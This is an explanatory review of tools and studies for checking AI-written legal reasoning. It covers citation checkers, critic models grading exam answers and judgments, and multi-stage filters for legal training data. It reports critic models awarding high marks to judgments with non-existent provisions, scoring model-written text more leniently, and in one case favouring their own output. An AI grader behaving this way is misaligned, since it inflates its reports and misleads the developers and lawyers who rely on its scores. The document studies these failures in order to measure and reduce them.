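Black's *Fighting Hallucinations*, a buyer's guide for the *ABA Journal*, describes seven citation checkers sold to lawyers. Some, including LawDroid CiteCheck AI and BrentWorks CiteSentinel (which starts at $19.99 per document), only confirm that a case exists. Others are advertised as testing whether a case supports the text that cites it. BriefCatch RealityCheck, for example, combines a database lookup with AI analysis to find misquotations and inaccurate holdings.

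According to LawNext's *Clearbrief launches cite check report* (2025), Clearbrief's report flags missing cases, formatting errors and citations with a low "semantic score", which can mean that the source doesn't support the sentence. The company says it can also check citations that have only a Westlaw number by matching them to its own case data. The checker uses "classic" rather than generative AI, so it should not invent text. Its scores could still be wrong. If they mainly measure similarity of meaning, a sentence that states the opposite of a holding might score well because it shares nearly all its vocabulary with the opinion.

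Black gives no accuracy figures for any of the seven products, and a limited search found no independent test of them. The closest thing to one is the LawNext journalist's informal trial of LawDroid's checker. The checker caught the cases he had invented but also rejected some real ones.

Vendors' own descriptions are a poor guide to whether their tools hallucinate. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) compares old and current versions of companies' web pages, mostly for research and drafting tools. In 2024 LexisNexis published a post titled "How Lexis+ AI Delivers Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations". It has since changed the title to promise "Trustworthy" citations and removed the opening paragraph about hallucination-free citations. One lawyer quoted that paragraph to a court to explain why he had trusted the tool, and was later fined $3,500.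 However, LLRX found little evidence that Harvey, another legal AI company, had ever promised output free of hallucinations, and Harvey published its own hallucination rate in 2024.

Buyers can test a citation checker themselves instead of relying on such claims. Liu and colleagues suggest that public agencies use LePhantomCite to audit a checker before they buy it, and a law firm could run a similar test by planting errors in old briefs.

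## How far can a model's score for legal reasoning be trusted?

The last sentence of the Pruitt passage, which says the court of appeals must reverse, cites no source. To catch that error, a critic model has to grade the whole analysis, including whether the conclusion follows from the law and the facts. Studies comparing critics' grades with people's have had very different results. On the whole, they support using the grades to compare models more strongly than using them to accept or reject a single analysis.

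### How a critic grades an analysis

Anyone setting up a critic model has to decide what it scores and on what scale, whether it is given a reference answer, whether it solves the problem itself before scoring, and what minimum score to accept.

*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of German law questions, uses a critic model to grade exam answers. The critic receives the case, an expert's solution and the answer, then scores the answer on ten criteria that total 100 points. The result is worth 20 points, legal knowledge and the application of law to facts 15 each, and language only 3.

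For most criteria, the instructions describe what earns high, middle and low marks. An answer gets about 13 to 15 points for application if it ties its arguments to the facts throughout. It gets 8 to 11 if it sometimes relies on abstract formulas, and at most 7 if it mostly recites definitions or gives no reasons for its results. A table converts the total out of 100 to the 18-point scale of German law exams, with 50 points needed to pass.

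The critic must accept a defensible solution that differs from the expert's and must not penalize the same mistake twice. In the Pruitt passage, it would mark down the false rule that the deadline runs from receipt, but give credit for counting the days correctly from 9 March. This is fair to a student, but riskier when the score decides whether an analysis becomes training data, because the later steps still apply the wrong deadline.

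If there is no reference answer, a developer can have the critic solve the problem before it reads the answer it is grading. This should make the critic less likely to follow that answer's reasoning uncritically, but a critic that gets the law wrong will reject sound answers. The three main studies of legal grading all supplied a reference answer, so they don't show how well this works.

Here is a version of the Pruitt passage with only the last error left in. It gives the correct dates and rule, finds that she appealed in time, and concludes that the court of appeals must reverse. A critic using the German criteria might grade it like this:

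| Criterion | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Result | 10 of 20 | The appeal was in time, but nothing supports a reversal |
| Application of law to facts | 7 of 15 | The dates are applied correctly, but the last step has no reasoning |
| Legal knowledge | 15 of 15 | The rule and its starting point are right |
| Other seven criteria | 50 of 50 | No faults |
| Total | 82 of 100 | Pass |

The critic found the unsupported conclusion but still passed the analysis. Even if it had given no points for the result and the application, the total would be 65, well above the pass mark. A developer who wants to reject such analyses needs a separate rule that rejects any analysis with certain errors, whatever its total.

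Invented case facts could lower a score even less. The German criteria list misreported facts under formal care, which is worth 2 points, so an invented date might hardly affect the total unless it also lowered the mark for something else.

### High marks for failed judgments

The most unfavourable result comes from the 2025 exam for members of Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. In the written part, candidates have two hours to draft a judgment from a set of facts. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, had three models take this part under the same time limit. The official committee and GPT-4o both graded the judgments, with GPT-4o using eight criteria from the committee's documents and an answer key.

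| Judgment written by | Committee's score | GPT-4o's score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6, a small Polish model | 8 | 85 |

To pass, a candidate needs 50 of 100 points and must make no "cardinal" errors. The committee failed all three judgments, while GPT-4o gave each far more than 50 points. The largest gap was in the use of legal provisions, where each judgment got 0 of 30 points from the committee and 28 from GPT-4o. The committee had found that the judgments cited provisions that didn't exist and real ones that didn't apply.

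GPT-4o missed or did not penalize errors that it should have caught using its answer key. The key included the amount of costs and who had to pay them, but the committee found that all three judgments handled costs wrongly. The judgments also named a panel of three, although the key showed that the case had a single adjudicator. Giving a critic the right answer therefore doesn't ensure that it compares the text with that answer carefully.

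This is a small test, with three texts about one case and a critic released in 2024. The committee also knew that models had written the judgments, which may have made it stricter. Its members said the texts were so much worse than human candidates' work that this knowledge didn't bias them. Some bias is still possible, but it could hardly account for gaps of 51 to 77 points. It also wouldn't explain why GPT-4o's scores for the best and worst judgments differed by only 5 points, when the committee's differed by 29.

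### Critics that agree with each other

In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) tested whether agreement between several critics is a reason to trust them, using GPT-5.4's analyses of freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The court considers four questions in these cases: whether the state interfered with the applicant's expression, whether the interference was prescribed by law, whether the interference had a legitimate aim, and whether it was necessary in a democratic society.

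Three senior law students compared the analyses with the court's own reasoning. They recorded whether each of the four steps was present and rated how thorough it was from 1 to 5. Three critic models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) followed the same procedure.

On thoroughness, the critics agreed with each other much more (alpha 0.41) than the students did (0.09). But each critic's ratings correlated with the students' average at only 0.16 for Claude, 0.24 for DeepSeek and 0.33 for GPT-5.5. Raina and colleagues conclude that the critics are consistent but not a valid substitute for human graders.

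The students' alpha makes their ratings look worse than they were. The ratings were within one point of each other 87% of the time, but alpha discounts the agreement expected by chance, which was high because nearly all the ratings were 4 or 5.

The same clustering makes it harder to draw conclusions about the critics, because ratings that hardly vary can't correlate strongly with anything. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. If 0.09 is the reliability of one student's ratings, the reliability of the average of three is

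3 × 0.09 / (1 + 2 × 0.09) ≈ 0.23

The expected correlation for even a perfect critic is then only about 0.48, the square root of 0.23. GPT-5.5 reached roughly two-thirds of that and Claude one-third. Raina and colleagues may well be right to suspect that the critics share a mistaken view of legal reasoning, but the ratings are too coarse to establish it.

Averages were more informative than individual scores. GPT-5.4 wrote its analyses under three different prompts, and on average the students and critics ranked the prompts in the same order. Both groups gave the best ratings to analyses written with an expert's description of the four steps.

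Checking whether a model predicted the right outcome can't replace grading its reasoning. How thorough an analysis was had almost no correlation (0.08) with whether it predicted the court's decision. The court found a violation in 77% of the cases, so a program that always answered "violation" would have been as accurate as GPT-5.4 was under two of the three prompts.

### Can a critic replace a human grader?

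Human graders of law exams often disagree. Nagl and colleagues cite a German study in which 23 graders marked the same 15 exams. On average, the highest and lowest marks for an exam were 6.47 points apart on the 18-point scale. A critic model can't match every grader when they disagree this much, so a fairer test is whether it differs from graders more than they differ from one another.

Nagl and colleagues tested this with 45 exam solutions. People wrote 15 without AI and 15 with it, and models wrote the other 15. Three reviewers marked each solution without knowing who or what had written it. The highest and lowest marks for the same solution differed by an average of 23.9 points out of 100. The main critic was GPT-5.4-mini.

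| | Solutions by people, with or without AI | Solutions by models |
|---|---|---|
| Number of solutions | 30 | 15 |
| Correlation with reviewers' average | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Average distance from reviewers' average | 10.8 points | 13.1 points |
| Kappa for pass or fail | 0.60 | 0.40 |

These distances are similar to those between human reviewers. If reviewers' marks vary by the amount reported and follow a normal distribution, a fourth reviewer would be about 13 points from the average of the other three. GPT-5.4-mini was slightly closer than that on solutions written by people and about as close on solutions written by models.

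Nagl and colleagues also used a formal replacement test, which works as follows:

1. Set aside one reviewer's marks.
2. For each solution, see whether the critic or that reviewer comes closer to the marks of the remaining reviewers.
3. Test whether the critic does well enough overall, with an allowance in its favour because it costs less than a person.
4. Repeat this for every reviewer. The critic passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

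GPT-5.4-mini passed the test on solutions written by people, succeeding against three of five reviewers, but failed on solutions written by models, succeeding against none. The results were the same in a second version of the test, which measured closeness to the mark of one expert, who had written the case. The failure matters more for checking AI legal analysis, because a model writes the text being checked.

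Both results are uncertain. Each reviewer had marked only 7 to 11 of the models' solutions, while the test's designers recommend 50 to 100, so even a good critic could easily fail. GPT-5.4-mini came at least as close as one reviewer in 67% of cases, but there were too few cases for this to count as a success. The critic passed on people's solutions, but the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 15% to 95%.

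The evidence still leans against trusting a model's score. GPT-5.4-mini came at least as close as the reviewer 62% of the time on solutions written by people, but only 41% of the time on solutions written by models. Five other critics also failed the test on models' solutions.

As in the human rights study, the critics agreed well on average scores. Each of the other five critics ranked the benchmark's twelve AI systems in nearly the same order as GPT-5.4-mini did (correlations of 0.92 to 0.97). Whether people would rank the systems the same way is less clear, because the reviewers marked only one or two solutions from each of eleven systems and none from the twelfth.

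### Do reference answers and narrow criteria help?

More precise criteria might explain why agreement was so much better in Germany than in Poland. GPT-4o had only a short description of each criterion and could award up to 30 points for it, whereas the German instructions described each level of performance. Having a reference can't explain the difference, because all three studies gave their critics one.

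But the German study also used newer critics, and its solutions varied more in quality. The average human mark for the AI systems ranged from about 20 to 78, while the ratings in the human rights study clustered near the top of the scale. A critic can agree with people more easily when some answers are obviously much better than others.

Comparisons within a single study are better evidence, and Raina and colleagues describe two from 2025. GreekBarBench, a test based on Greek bar exams, found that critics agreed with experts only when the scoring instructions pointed to specific passages in an expert's answer. LeMAJ split answers into small legal statements and graded each one, which improved agreement with experts even without a reference answer. Both results suggest that narrow criteria help critics grade as experts do.

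A reference can also mislead a critic if the reference's author had more information than the model. In *Tergek v. Türkiye*, a case about printouts sent to a prisoner, the human rights court accepted that the interference had a legal basis because neither side disputed it. GPT-5.4's materials did not include the parties' arguments, so it could not infer that the point was undisputed. A critic that compares GPT-5.4's analysis with the court's reasoning may mark the analysis down for omitting that fact.

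Narrow questions with official answers avoid some of these problems. *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) collects 876 questions that South Korea's National Fire Agency had answered about fire-safety rules. One person asked whether an open corridor affects the floor area used to decide if a storey counts as "windowless". The agency replied that a decree under the Building Act governs the calculation, which uses the centrelines of the structure. A critic with that answer has to check one rule and one result, a much smaller task than grading a judgment.

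Chae and colleagues also wrote 3,395 multiple-choice questions that a program can grade without a critic. Each question depends on two linked provisions. A model should choose the substantive answer when it sees both provisions and "cannot be answered" when it sees only the first. They discarded 1,076 draft questions that could be answered from the first provision alone and another 58 that couldn't be answered even with both. The questions directly test whether a model draws a conclusion that its sources don't support, although choosing an option is easier than writing an analysis.

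In a more favourable but unconfirmed set of figures from 2026, a critic model's judgments matched the official answers to statute questions 88.3% of the time. It wrongly passed 0.9% of all items and wrongly failed 10.8%. If these figures are right, most of the critic's mistakes came from being too strict, which is safer when filtering out bad analyses. But the 0.9% could still be a large share of the faulty answers. Among 1,000 answers, the 9 wrongly passed would be 3% of the faulty ones if 300 were faulty, and 30% if only 30 were.

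LexPilot (2026) is said to have reached a kappa of 0.85, higher than any pass-or-fail agreement in the German study. A single coefficient doesn't show which errors the critic missed, or how hard they were to see. In AppellateGen (2026), the reported correlation was lowest for factual consistency, at 0.453. That would fit the German results, where agreement was lowest on presentation and form, which includes the criterion for misreported facts. However, that criterion has only 2 points, so its marks can't vary much.

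### Labelling errors step by step

A total score doesn't show where an analysis went wrong, so an alternative is to label each step. LegalReasoner (2025), which Raina and colleagues discuss, verifies and corrects a model's reasoning about Hong Kong court cases one step at a time, using types of error that experts defined. Another 2025 scheme for labelling legal reasoning chains has a category for factual hallucination, which separates invented facts from mistakes of law or logic.

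The labels for the original Pruitt passage might be:

| Step | Label |
|---|---|
| Her lawyer received the judgment on 9 March | Factual hallucination |
| The 30 days run from receipt | Misstated rule |
| The Ninth Circuit confirmed this in *Harlow* | Fabricated authority |
| Pruitt filed in time | Correct result from false premises |
| The court of appeals must reverse | Does not follow |

The fourth label is the hardest to express as a score because it describes a true statement that follows from false steps. A critic therefore needs to judge separately whether each step is true and whether it follows from earlier ones.

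Critic models are much better at detecting whether a step is present than at judging its quality. In the human rights study, they matched the students on whether a step was present 96% to 98% of the time, despite the weak correlations on thoroughness. A step can be present but incomplete, as in GPT-5.4's analysis of *Tergek* under the expert prompt. The model discussed lawfulness at length and wrote that the facts strongly supported finding the interference unlawful. That finding would have been enough to establish a violation, but the model moved on to the next step without drawing this conclusion.

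It is also unclear whether a critic can judge steps independently of the result. Among 6,959 model solutions to published German exam cases, Nagl and colleagues found only 18 with a correct result and weak application of the law, and 16 with an incorrect result and strong application. They conclude that solutions are rarely strong in one respect and weak in the other. But in *LexAgentHallu*, most correct answers to objective questions came with a substantive error.

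The two studies define errors differently and use different tasks, which could explain much of the contrast. The German critic also scored the result and the application in the same response, so a correct result may have led it to score the reasoning higher. One way to test this would be to have the critic grade the steps before it sees the final answer.

### Biases in critics' scores

Karp and colleagues cite research in which critics favoured longer answers, were influenced by the order of the options, and changed their scores when the prompt changed. The legal studies suggest that some of these biases are stronger than others.

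The evidence on whether models favor longer answers is mixed. GPT-4o gave its highest score to Claude's Polish judgment, which was the longest at over 3,500 words, while the committee preferred GPT-4.1's. But GPT-4o also gave 85 points to Bielik's, which the committee found too short to understand. Length alone evidently didn't earn high marks in the German study, where GPT-5.4-mini gave at most half marks for application and depth to 992 exam solutions that the researchers classified as long but shallow.

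Fluent writing can mislead people as well as critic models. According to Karp and colleagues, the judgments at first looked legally valid to the Polish committee, which saw how poor the reasoning was only on closer reading. Fluency doesn't seem to have affected the German rankings much, because removing the marks for organisation, language and formal care left the order of the twelve systems unchanged.

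Nagl and colleagues found that, compared with the human reviewers, GPT-5.4-mini gave lower marks to solutions whose wording overlapped more with the expert's. This is the opposite of the concern that a critic with a reference answer might also reward similar wording instead of sound reasoning.

There is stronger evidence that critics are too generous to text written by models. The table shows how far each critic's average mark was above or below the reviewers' average in the German study.

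| Critic | Solutions by people, with or without AI | Solutions by models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −2.1 | +1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.6 | +6.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | +2.1 | +5.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +6.8 | +18.2 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | +8.7 | +16.7 |

Five of the six were more generous to models than to people, even though they weren't told who or what had written each solution. The true difference may be larger, because half of the people's solutions were written with AI. But only 15 solutions were by models, so the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

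Critics may also prefer their own output. Nagl and colleagues think any such effect is limited, because changing the critic hardly changed the ranking of systems. But one sign of it in their published scores is that GPT-5.4-mini scored its own 15 solutions 3.4 points above its average mark across all twelve systems. Each of the other five critics scored those solutions below its own average, by 1.2 to 7.7 points. The four other critics that graded their own solutions showed smaller differences or none, so the preference may be limited to GPT-5.4-mini.

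A critic's scores also vary between identical runs. GPT-5.4-mini graded the same solutions three times with the same prompt, and its marks had a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. At that level of variation, a solution whose marks average 52 would fall below the pass mark of 50 in roughly 28% of runs. Changing the prompt's wording can have a larger effect. In the test of cited pages, a stricter prompt tripled Gemini 2.5 Flash's false alarm rate.

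### Which remedies have been measured?

Averaging a critic model's marks over several runs reduces random variation, but the German results suggest that it doesn't reliably bring them closer to human reviewers' marks. When the average of three new runs replaced GPT-5.4-mini's original marks, the standard deviation of the differences between its marks and the reviewers' fell from 16.2 to 14.6 points on solutions written by models, but rose from 13.4 to 14.4 on solutions written by people.

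Subtracting each critic's average leniency from its marks does more to make pass rates comparable. The six German critics originally passed between 58% and 88% of the models' solutions, and between 46% and 62% after this correction. The correction can go too far, as it seems to have done for Gemini, whose pass rate fell from 74% to 46%. It also requires a sample marked by people, and it can't fix errors in individual scores because it shifts all of a critic's marks by the same amount.

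Using critics from several developers guards against one model's preference for its own work, but it won't remove errors that the critics share. In the human rights study, the three critics came from different companies but still agreed with each other more closely than with the students. Neither that study nor the German one reports whether the combined score of several critics is closer to human marks than the best single critic's score.

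Outside law, G-Eval (2023) had a critic reason step by step and fill in a structured form. Karp and colleagues report that this produced much higher correlations with human raters, although G-Eval noted a bias towards text written by models. For legal answers, the most direct evidence favours the narrower criteria in GreekBarBench and LeMAJ. Experts have to write such criteria for every new problem, unless a model can reliably split answers into small statements, as LeMAJ tries to do.

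## What is gained by combining the checks?

A text match can't show whether a conclusion follows from its premises, a critic model can accept a wrong page reference that a text search would reject, and lawyers have time to read only part of a large dataset. Developers who use models to write legal reasoning for training therefore often run several checks in turn. The gain depends on how often one check catches errors that the others miss, which developers have rarely measured.

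### GRACE, from statute to trained model

Xu and colleagues built GRACE, their Canadian dataset, as follows:

1. A program discarded repealed acts and very short documents, and split long acts at their headings.
2. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, a Google model, wrote scenarios and questions about each act and quoted the provisions it relied on. It could decline an act, for example if the text depended too heavily on regulations that it did not have.
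3. Nemotron 3 Ultra, from Nvidia, answered each question with the act in its prompt.
4. A program ran the six-tier quotation match on both models' quotations and removed the questions that failed it.
5. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, scored a sample of the remaining answers.
6. A Canadian legal expert was to review some of the examples, but did not finish before the paper's deadline.

Xu and colleagues chose models from different families to reduce the risk that a model would favour its own work. GLM-5.2 had to work through the statute before it read an answer's conclusion, and had to name a specific defect whenever it withheld full marks. It scored grounding, soundness, completeness and fit with the task, and any score of 2 or lower removed the item.

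The dataset also makes it easy to test for unsupported conclusions, which rules usually can't find. Of the 1,915 questions, 334 are deliberately missing a fact that the answer depends on. Nemotron isn't told which ones, and must label the information in each question "sufficient" or "insufficient". If it labels one of the 334 "sufficient", either it drew a conclusion too early or Gemini left in enough facts to answer the question. A program can find every such mismatch by comparing two labels.

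Having the critic check only a sample protects the dataset much less than a full check would. Xu and colleagues kept the items that GLM-5.2 hadn't read, reasoning that an unread item is not necessarily defective. Any faults in those items therefore stay in the set, as they would if lawyers had read only a sample. Xu and colleagues don't report the size of their sample or the share that failed.

They ran the same match on the small model trained on GRACE, using 195 questions about acts it had not seen in training. The share of untraceable quotations rose from 19.5% with the statute in the prompt to 83.2% without it.

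Every quotation in the training data had passed the match, but the trained model still produced untraceable quotations when given the statute. Its rate was almost the same as the untrained model's 21.1%. The main change was that it quoted far more often, 344 times compared with 57, so its answers contained about 67 untraceable quotations instead of 12. The trained model's output therefore still needs to be checked, even when its training data has been filtered.

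### Four other pipelines

Other projects combine checks differently. *LegalOne* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a family of models for Chinese law on reasoning that a larger model wrote with access to statutes and experts' protocols. *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data* (Bashir, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) generated questions and answers at four levels of difficulty from German statutes. *Legal-R1* (Pang, Han and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent to search for Chinese legal sources. *Autodata* (Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) had an agent write questions from court opinions and other legal documents and revise them until a critic accepted them.

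| Dataset | Checks, in order | Items kept |
|---|---|---|
| LegalOne, by Li and colleagues | Rules against truncated, duplicated and mixed-language text, then a critic | 500,000, including general data |
| German statutes, by Bashir and colleagues | A critic that sees the statute | 23,905 of 31,777 |
| Legal-R1, by Pang and colleagues | A test of whether the source suits the task, then rules against overlap with test sets, bad format and leaked answers | 18,940 |
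| Autodata's legal set, by Kulikov and colleagues | Trial answers from a small and a large model, then a critic, with revision after each rejection | 2,800 from 7,800 documents |

None of these accounts of filtering reports what share of the kept items are faulty. The number removed is a poor substitute for that figure, because the checks also reject items for reasons other than error.

The German critic removed a quarter of the candidates, mostly from the two easiest levels, where the generator often produced several paraphrases of one question. It kept all 441 items at the hardest level, which combine several provisions, but that count doesn't show whether the items are sound or the critic missed their faults. With no rejections in 441, the critic's underlying rejection rate at that level is probably below 0.7%. Fewer than 1% of those items would then be faulty if the critic catches 70%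 of faults, but nearly 7% could be if it catches only 10% of faults in items this complex.

One of the easier sample items shows how much discretion the critic has. The provision states only that possession passes to the heir. A client asks whether he must wait for court proceedings before he can access his late brother's belongings, and the model answer is that he need not. Bashir and colleagues require answers to add no outside assumptions, so a strict reader could object that a sentence about possession doesn't settle what proceedings the heir might need.

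LegalOne's text preparation makes checking harder. After the larger model writes its reasoning, Li and colleagues prompt a model to remove direct citations and rewrite borrowed material as if it came from memory. They do this because users won't supply the statutes, and a model trained to rely on them might invent citations when they are missing. GRACE's closed-book result suggests this concern is reasonable. But the critic then scores only the question, the reasoning and the answer, so it has to judge the law largely from memory. A program also has few citations left to look up.

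Pang and colleagues try to prevent errors before a model writes anything. For example, a text that contains only legal definitions can't support a question about sentencing, so the pipeline skips that combination. This removes one cause of invented facts. The later rules mainly keep items useful, since a question that gives away its own answer teaches little. A wrong answer in the right format could pass all of these rules. Pang and colleagues require answers to be legally valid but describe no expert review to confirm this.

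Autodata's critic accepts a question partly for its teaching value, so the questions it rejects aren't necessarily wrong. Kimi K2.6 both writes and judges the questions, the arrangement Xu and colleagues set out to avoid.

### The arithmetic of two checks

In a hypothetical example, a developer has 10,000 analyses, of which 1,000 are faulty. A rule-based filter catches 50% of the faulty ones and wrongly flags 2% of the sound ones. A critic model catches 70% of the faulty ones and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. The developer discards every analysis that either check flags.

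The filter removes 500 faulty and 180 sound analyses, leaving 500 faulty and 8,820 sound. If the critic's misses are unrelated to the filter's, it catches 350 of the remaining 500 faulty analyses. It also discards 882 sound ones. The final set has 8,088 analyses, 150 of them faulty.

The critic may instead catch the same easy errors as the filter. It still finds 700 of the original 1,000 faulty analyses, but the filter has already removed 500 of those 700. The critic therefore catches only 200 more, and 300 faulty analyses remain among 8,238.

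| Checks | Faulty items left | All items left | Residual defect rate | Sound items lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter only | 500 | 9,320 | 5.4% | 180 |
| Critic only | 300 | 8,400 | 3.6% | 900 |
| Both, with independent misses | 150 | 8,088 | 1.9% | 1,062 |
| Both, when the critic catches everything the filter caught | 300 | 8,238 | 3.6% | 1,062 |

When the checks overlap completely, adding the filter does not improve the quality of the final set. The same 300 faulty analyses would remain if the developer used only the critic, and the filter discards another 162 sound ones.

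For any two checks, let *d* be the share of faulty items at the start, *r*₁ and *r*₂ the checks' recall, and *f*₁ and *f*₂ their false alarm rates. The residual defect rate is

*d*(1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂) / [*d*(1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂) + (1 − *d*)(1 − *f*₁)(1 − *f*₂)]

*r*₂ and *f*₂ must be measured on items that have already passed the first check. In the overlapping case, the critic's recall is 70% on the full set but 40% (200 out of 500) on the items that passed. Testing a critic on unfiltered text therefore can't show what it will add to a filter.

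The two checks can also miss different analyses. The critic in the example misses 300 faulty analyses, and the filter could in principle catch all of them. Separate recall figures of 50% and 70% are thus compatible with anything from 0 to 300 faulty analyses remaining. Few are most likely to remain when the checks target different errors, such as a database lookup for fabricated authorities and a critic for unsupported conclusions.

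As with a single check, precision falls when errors are rare. If 1,000 of the 10,000 analyses are faulty and the two checks miss errors independently, they discard 850 faulty and 1,062 sound analyses, a precision of 44%. If only 100 were faulty, the same checks would discard 85 faulty and 1,168 sound analyses, and precision would drop to 7%. The defect rate would fall from 1% to about 0.2%, but the developer would discard nearly 14 sound analyses for every faulty one.

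### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Models from different developers share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' answers in two public collections of test results, Hugging Face and HELM. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer on average 42% of the time in Hugging Face and 60% in HELM. These rates were at least about double what chance would produce.

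Models from the same developer or with the same design agreed more often, which supports using different model families for writing and judging. But more accurate models also shared more of their errors, so replacing a weak critic with a strong one could reduce misses while making the remaining ones more like the writer's mistakes.

The overlap seems larger still in at least one legal test. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models in the study was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and erred independently, a majority vote would be right more than 99% of the time.

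At least one of the 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a developer without the answer key would not know which answer was correct.

These tests are all multiple-choice, so they measure whether models choose the same wrong answer, not whether a critic misses the same fault in another model's analysis. A question with one tempting wrong option will also produce more agreement than an open-ended task. Still, a model that gets a rule wrong when answering a question will probably get it wrong when judging an answer. If the writer and the critic both count an appeal deadline from receipt of the judgment, the critic will pass the error in the Pruitt passage unless it reads the rule.

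A database lookup doesn't rely on such beliefs, although it has gaps of its own. This is a reason to expect a larger gain from adding a lookup to a critic than from adding a second critic.

### Tests with and without a layer

The cleanest way to measure a check's contribution is an ablation, an experiment that removes the check and leaves everything else unchanged. A limited search found no legal study that removed a single check and counted the errors that remained.

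The German study comes close to isolating the filter's effect, but it changes the quality of the questions at the same time. On questions about the Civil Code, Google's Gemma 3 scored 36.8% before training, 46.6% after training on unfiltered data from a simple prompt, and 76.4% after training on the graded and filtered data. Meta's Llama 3.1 fell from 39.2% to 37.6% with the simple data and reached 59.2% with the graded and filtered data. Bashir and colleagues deliberately left the simple data unfiltered, so the comparison can't separate the filter's effect from that of better questions. Training separately on all 31,777 candidates and on the 23,905 that passed the filter would have isolated the filter's effect.

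Autodata compares ordinary questions with questions from the loop, using the same writer, the same documents and 2,800 questions in each training set. On a separate legal test graded by GPT-5, the small model scored 0.280 before training, 0.377 after training on the ordinary questions and 0.441 after training on those from the loop. The critic's feedback also made the questions shorter and easier, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of filtering either. Higher scores also don't show that the training data contained fewer errors.

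Outside law, *Accordion-Thinking* (2026) tested a rule-based filter more directly. The study trained models to summarise their own reasoning as they work, using data written under a strict or a lax prompt, with and without the filter. The filter consistently improved task accuracy, and the strict prompt also made a large difference. These results don't show how many faulty items the filter removed.

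*KGHaluBench* (2026) measured how much layered checks help with general factual claims. A small, fast model compares each claim with a reference, a larger language model takes the claims that the first can't settle, and a final step decides the few that are left. This procedure matched human judgement 87.7% of the time, compared with 79.2% for a single automated judge. The improvement is encouraging, but whether a source supports a legal claim is harder to judge than most of the facts in an encyclopedia.

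Few of these sources combine rules, critics and people in one pipeline. The closest legal example is the pipeline Zhou and colleagues used to build their test of legal agents. They compared models' answers with an answer key to select hard questions, used a critic to select open-ended ones, and added a human step at each stage. They explain that a single rule would have discarded too many open-ended questions or kept too many easy ones with fixed answers. Because the pipeline was designed to choose questions, it doesn't show how many errors each layer catches.

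### Does the order of the checks matter?

If each check only accepts or rejects items, and its decisions don't depend on its place in the sequence, the same items survive in any order, and the order affects only how much work the checks take. *Multi-Step Tool-Calling over Korean Open Public APIs* (2026), which describes training data for software agents, follows the usual pattern of starting with the check that takes the least work. Rules remove malformed and duplicate items, a critic removes badly posed ones, and then models solve the remaining tasks independently. The last stage is included because the first two don't detect wrong reference answers.

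Putting the filter first may reduce the critic's workload less than expected. In the illustrative example, it removes 680 of 10,000 analyses, a reduction of only 7%. The reduction is greater when a fast first check can approve items as well as reject them. In *KGHaluBench*, the small model settled 28% of the claims, taking an average of 0.36 seconds per claim, compared with 1.91 seconds for the larger model.

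The order of the checks matters when something rewrites the text between them. LegalOne's developers could verify citations before removing them, then check that the rewriting hadn't changed the law. *Unilaw-R1* (2025), which also builds legal training data, rewrites some of its reasoning after an answer check. A critic then scores the rewritten text together with the reasoning that passed the answer check. Because the critic comes last, it can catch faults that the rewriting introduced, and it can reject a correct answer with unsound reasoning.

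Repeated attempts create a different problem, because they give a faulty analysis more chances to pass the critic. Suppose that for some documents a model always writes a faulty analysis, and that the critic has a 30% chance of missing the fault on each attempt, independently of the others. If the model tries up to five times, a faulty analysis gets through for 83% of these documents (1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83), compared with 30% for a single attempt. The critic's feedback may help the model write a sound analysis, but it may also help it write one whose fault is harder to see. In Autodata, an accepted legal question took about five rounds on average.

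Experts can come last and read only the analyses that the other checks have flagged. In the example with independent misses, they would read 1,912 analyses, or about a fifth of the set. If they catch 80% of faulty analyses and wrongly flag 5% of sound ones, they restore 1,009 of the 1,062 sound analyses that would otherwise be lost, but also 170 faulty ones. The final set grows from 8,088 to 9,267, and its residual defect rate rises from 1.9% to 3.5%.

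Whether that trade-off is good depends on how much the developer values the restored analyses, some of which may be the most instructive in the set.

### Sound reasoning that the filters discard

A false alarm rate averages over easy and hard items, and a critic is likely to make more mistakes on the hard ones. In the illustrative set, 1,000 of the 9,000 sound analyses might be hard. If the critic wrongly flagged 30% of those and 7.5% of the others, its overall false alarm rate would still be 10%, but the share of hard analyses among the sound ones would fall from 11% to under 9% after filtering. Over several rounds of generation and filtering, this could leave the training data with few examples of the problems where a model most needs training.

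Requiring high marks on several scales makes such losses more likely. LegalOne's critic gives each item six scores from 1 to 10, including one for conciseness and one for language, and a single score below 7 removes the item. If a sound analysis had a 5% chance of falling short on each scale, independently of the others, it would have a 26% chance of removal. The scores are probably related, which would lower that figure. An analysis that needs many steps to handle an exception could still fail on conciseness.

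Filtering by agreement between models can discard correct answers. In the Colombian test, the best model beat the majority vote by 6.2 percentage points, so it must have been right and the majority wrong on at least 6.2% of the questions. A developer who kept only the answers that most models agreed on would have lost those correct answers and kept the majority's wrong ones.

But difficult questions aren't always useful for training. Kulikov and colleagues found that ordinary legal questions were too hard for their small model, which averaged 16% and often scored zero on every attempt at a question. Their training method relies on differences in score between attempts, so the model learns almost nothing from a question when every attempt scores zero. The revised questions raised the average to 28%. The discarded versions might still have made good test questions for a stronger model.

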